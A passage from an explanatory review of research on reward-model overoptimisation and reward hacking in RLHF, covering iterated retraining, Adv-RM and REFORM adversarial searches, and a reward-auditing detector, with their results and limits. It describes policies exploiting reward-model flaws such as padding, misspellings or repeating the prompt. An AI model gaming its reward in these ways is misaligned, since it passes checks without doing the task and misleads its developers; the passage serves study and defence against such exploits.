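If one correction isn't enough, a developer can keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled them, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

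Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and the policies' gold scores improved. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every variant of the method tested.

Keeping the data from all previous rounds worked far better than training only on the newest data or on a constant-size sample drawn from all the rounds. A developer who replaces old negatives with new ones may therefore bring back weaknesses that an earlier round had reduced.

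This result is more hopeful than the single retraining in counselling. The data differed in a useful way, because the gold model labelled every pair afresh and a high score from the old reward model did not make an answer more likely to be chosen. But the policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models at most 160 million, and the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, unlike people's. Repeated correction also does not always run out of flaws to fix. In the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds of patching.

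### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

A developer can also look for exploits before training the real policy. Adv-RM, the method from Bukharin and colleagues described in the first section, searches for answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. It uses these as rejected answers, paired with ordinary good ones, so every negative is hard by construction. The search also finds defects that a developer might never think of planting, such as a reply that only repeats the prompt.

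About 1,000 such pairs gave the best results. Adding more made the policy worse, probably because the examples were too similar. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. In reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter policy, judge models rated the trained policy above the starting one for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Bukharin and colleagues ran the same test on RRM and call it a strong baseline, but they found training with Adv-RM much more stable. They note that a developer can combine the two.

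The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The method also misses any mistake that both reward models share, and its labels are less certain than those of a checked edit. When the researchers attacked three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks.

REFORM, introduced in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for bad answers that the reward model scores too high. As each answer is written, a model trained to prefer bad answers generates five possible next words, and the target reward model's score helps to select one. The method also searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low. It enlarged the training data by only 10%, whereas the RRM version in the same study used eight times the original amount. On average, REFORM's reward models were more robust than RRM's to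 padding, misspellings and similar changes, but their accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

A judge model rated the answers from policies trained with REFORM as slightly less harmful. But the researchers stopped reinforcement learning early, so this result doesn't show how well the reward model would work under long optimisation. The search was also less complete for bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy would exploit. Considering more words at each step found more of these answers but made the text less readable.

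In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector on the exploits found by a search. During reinforcement learning, they reduce the reward for answers the detector flags as suspicious and leave the reward model itself unchanged.
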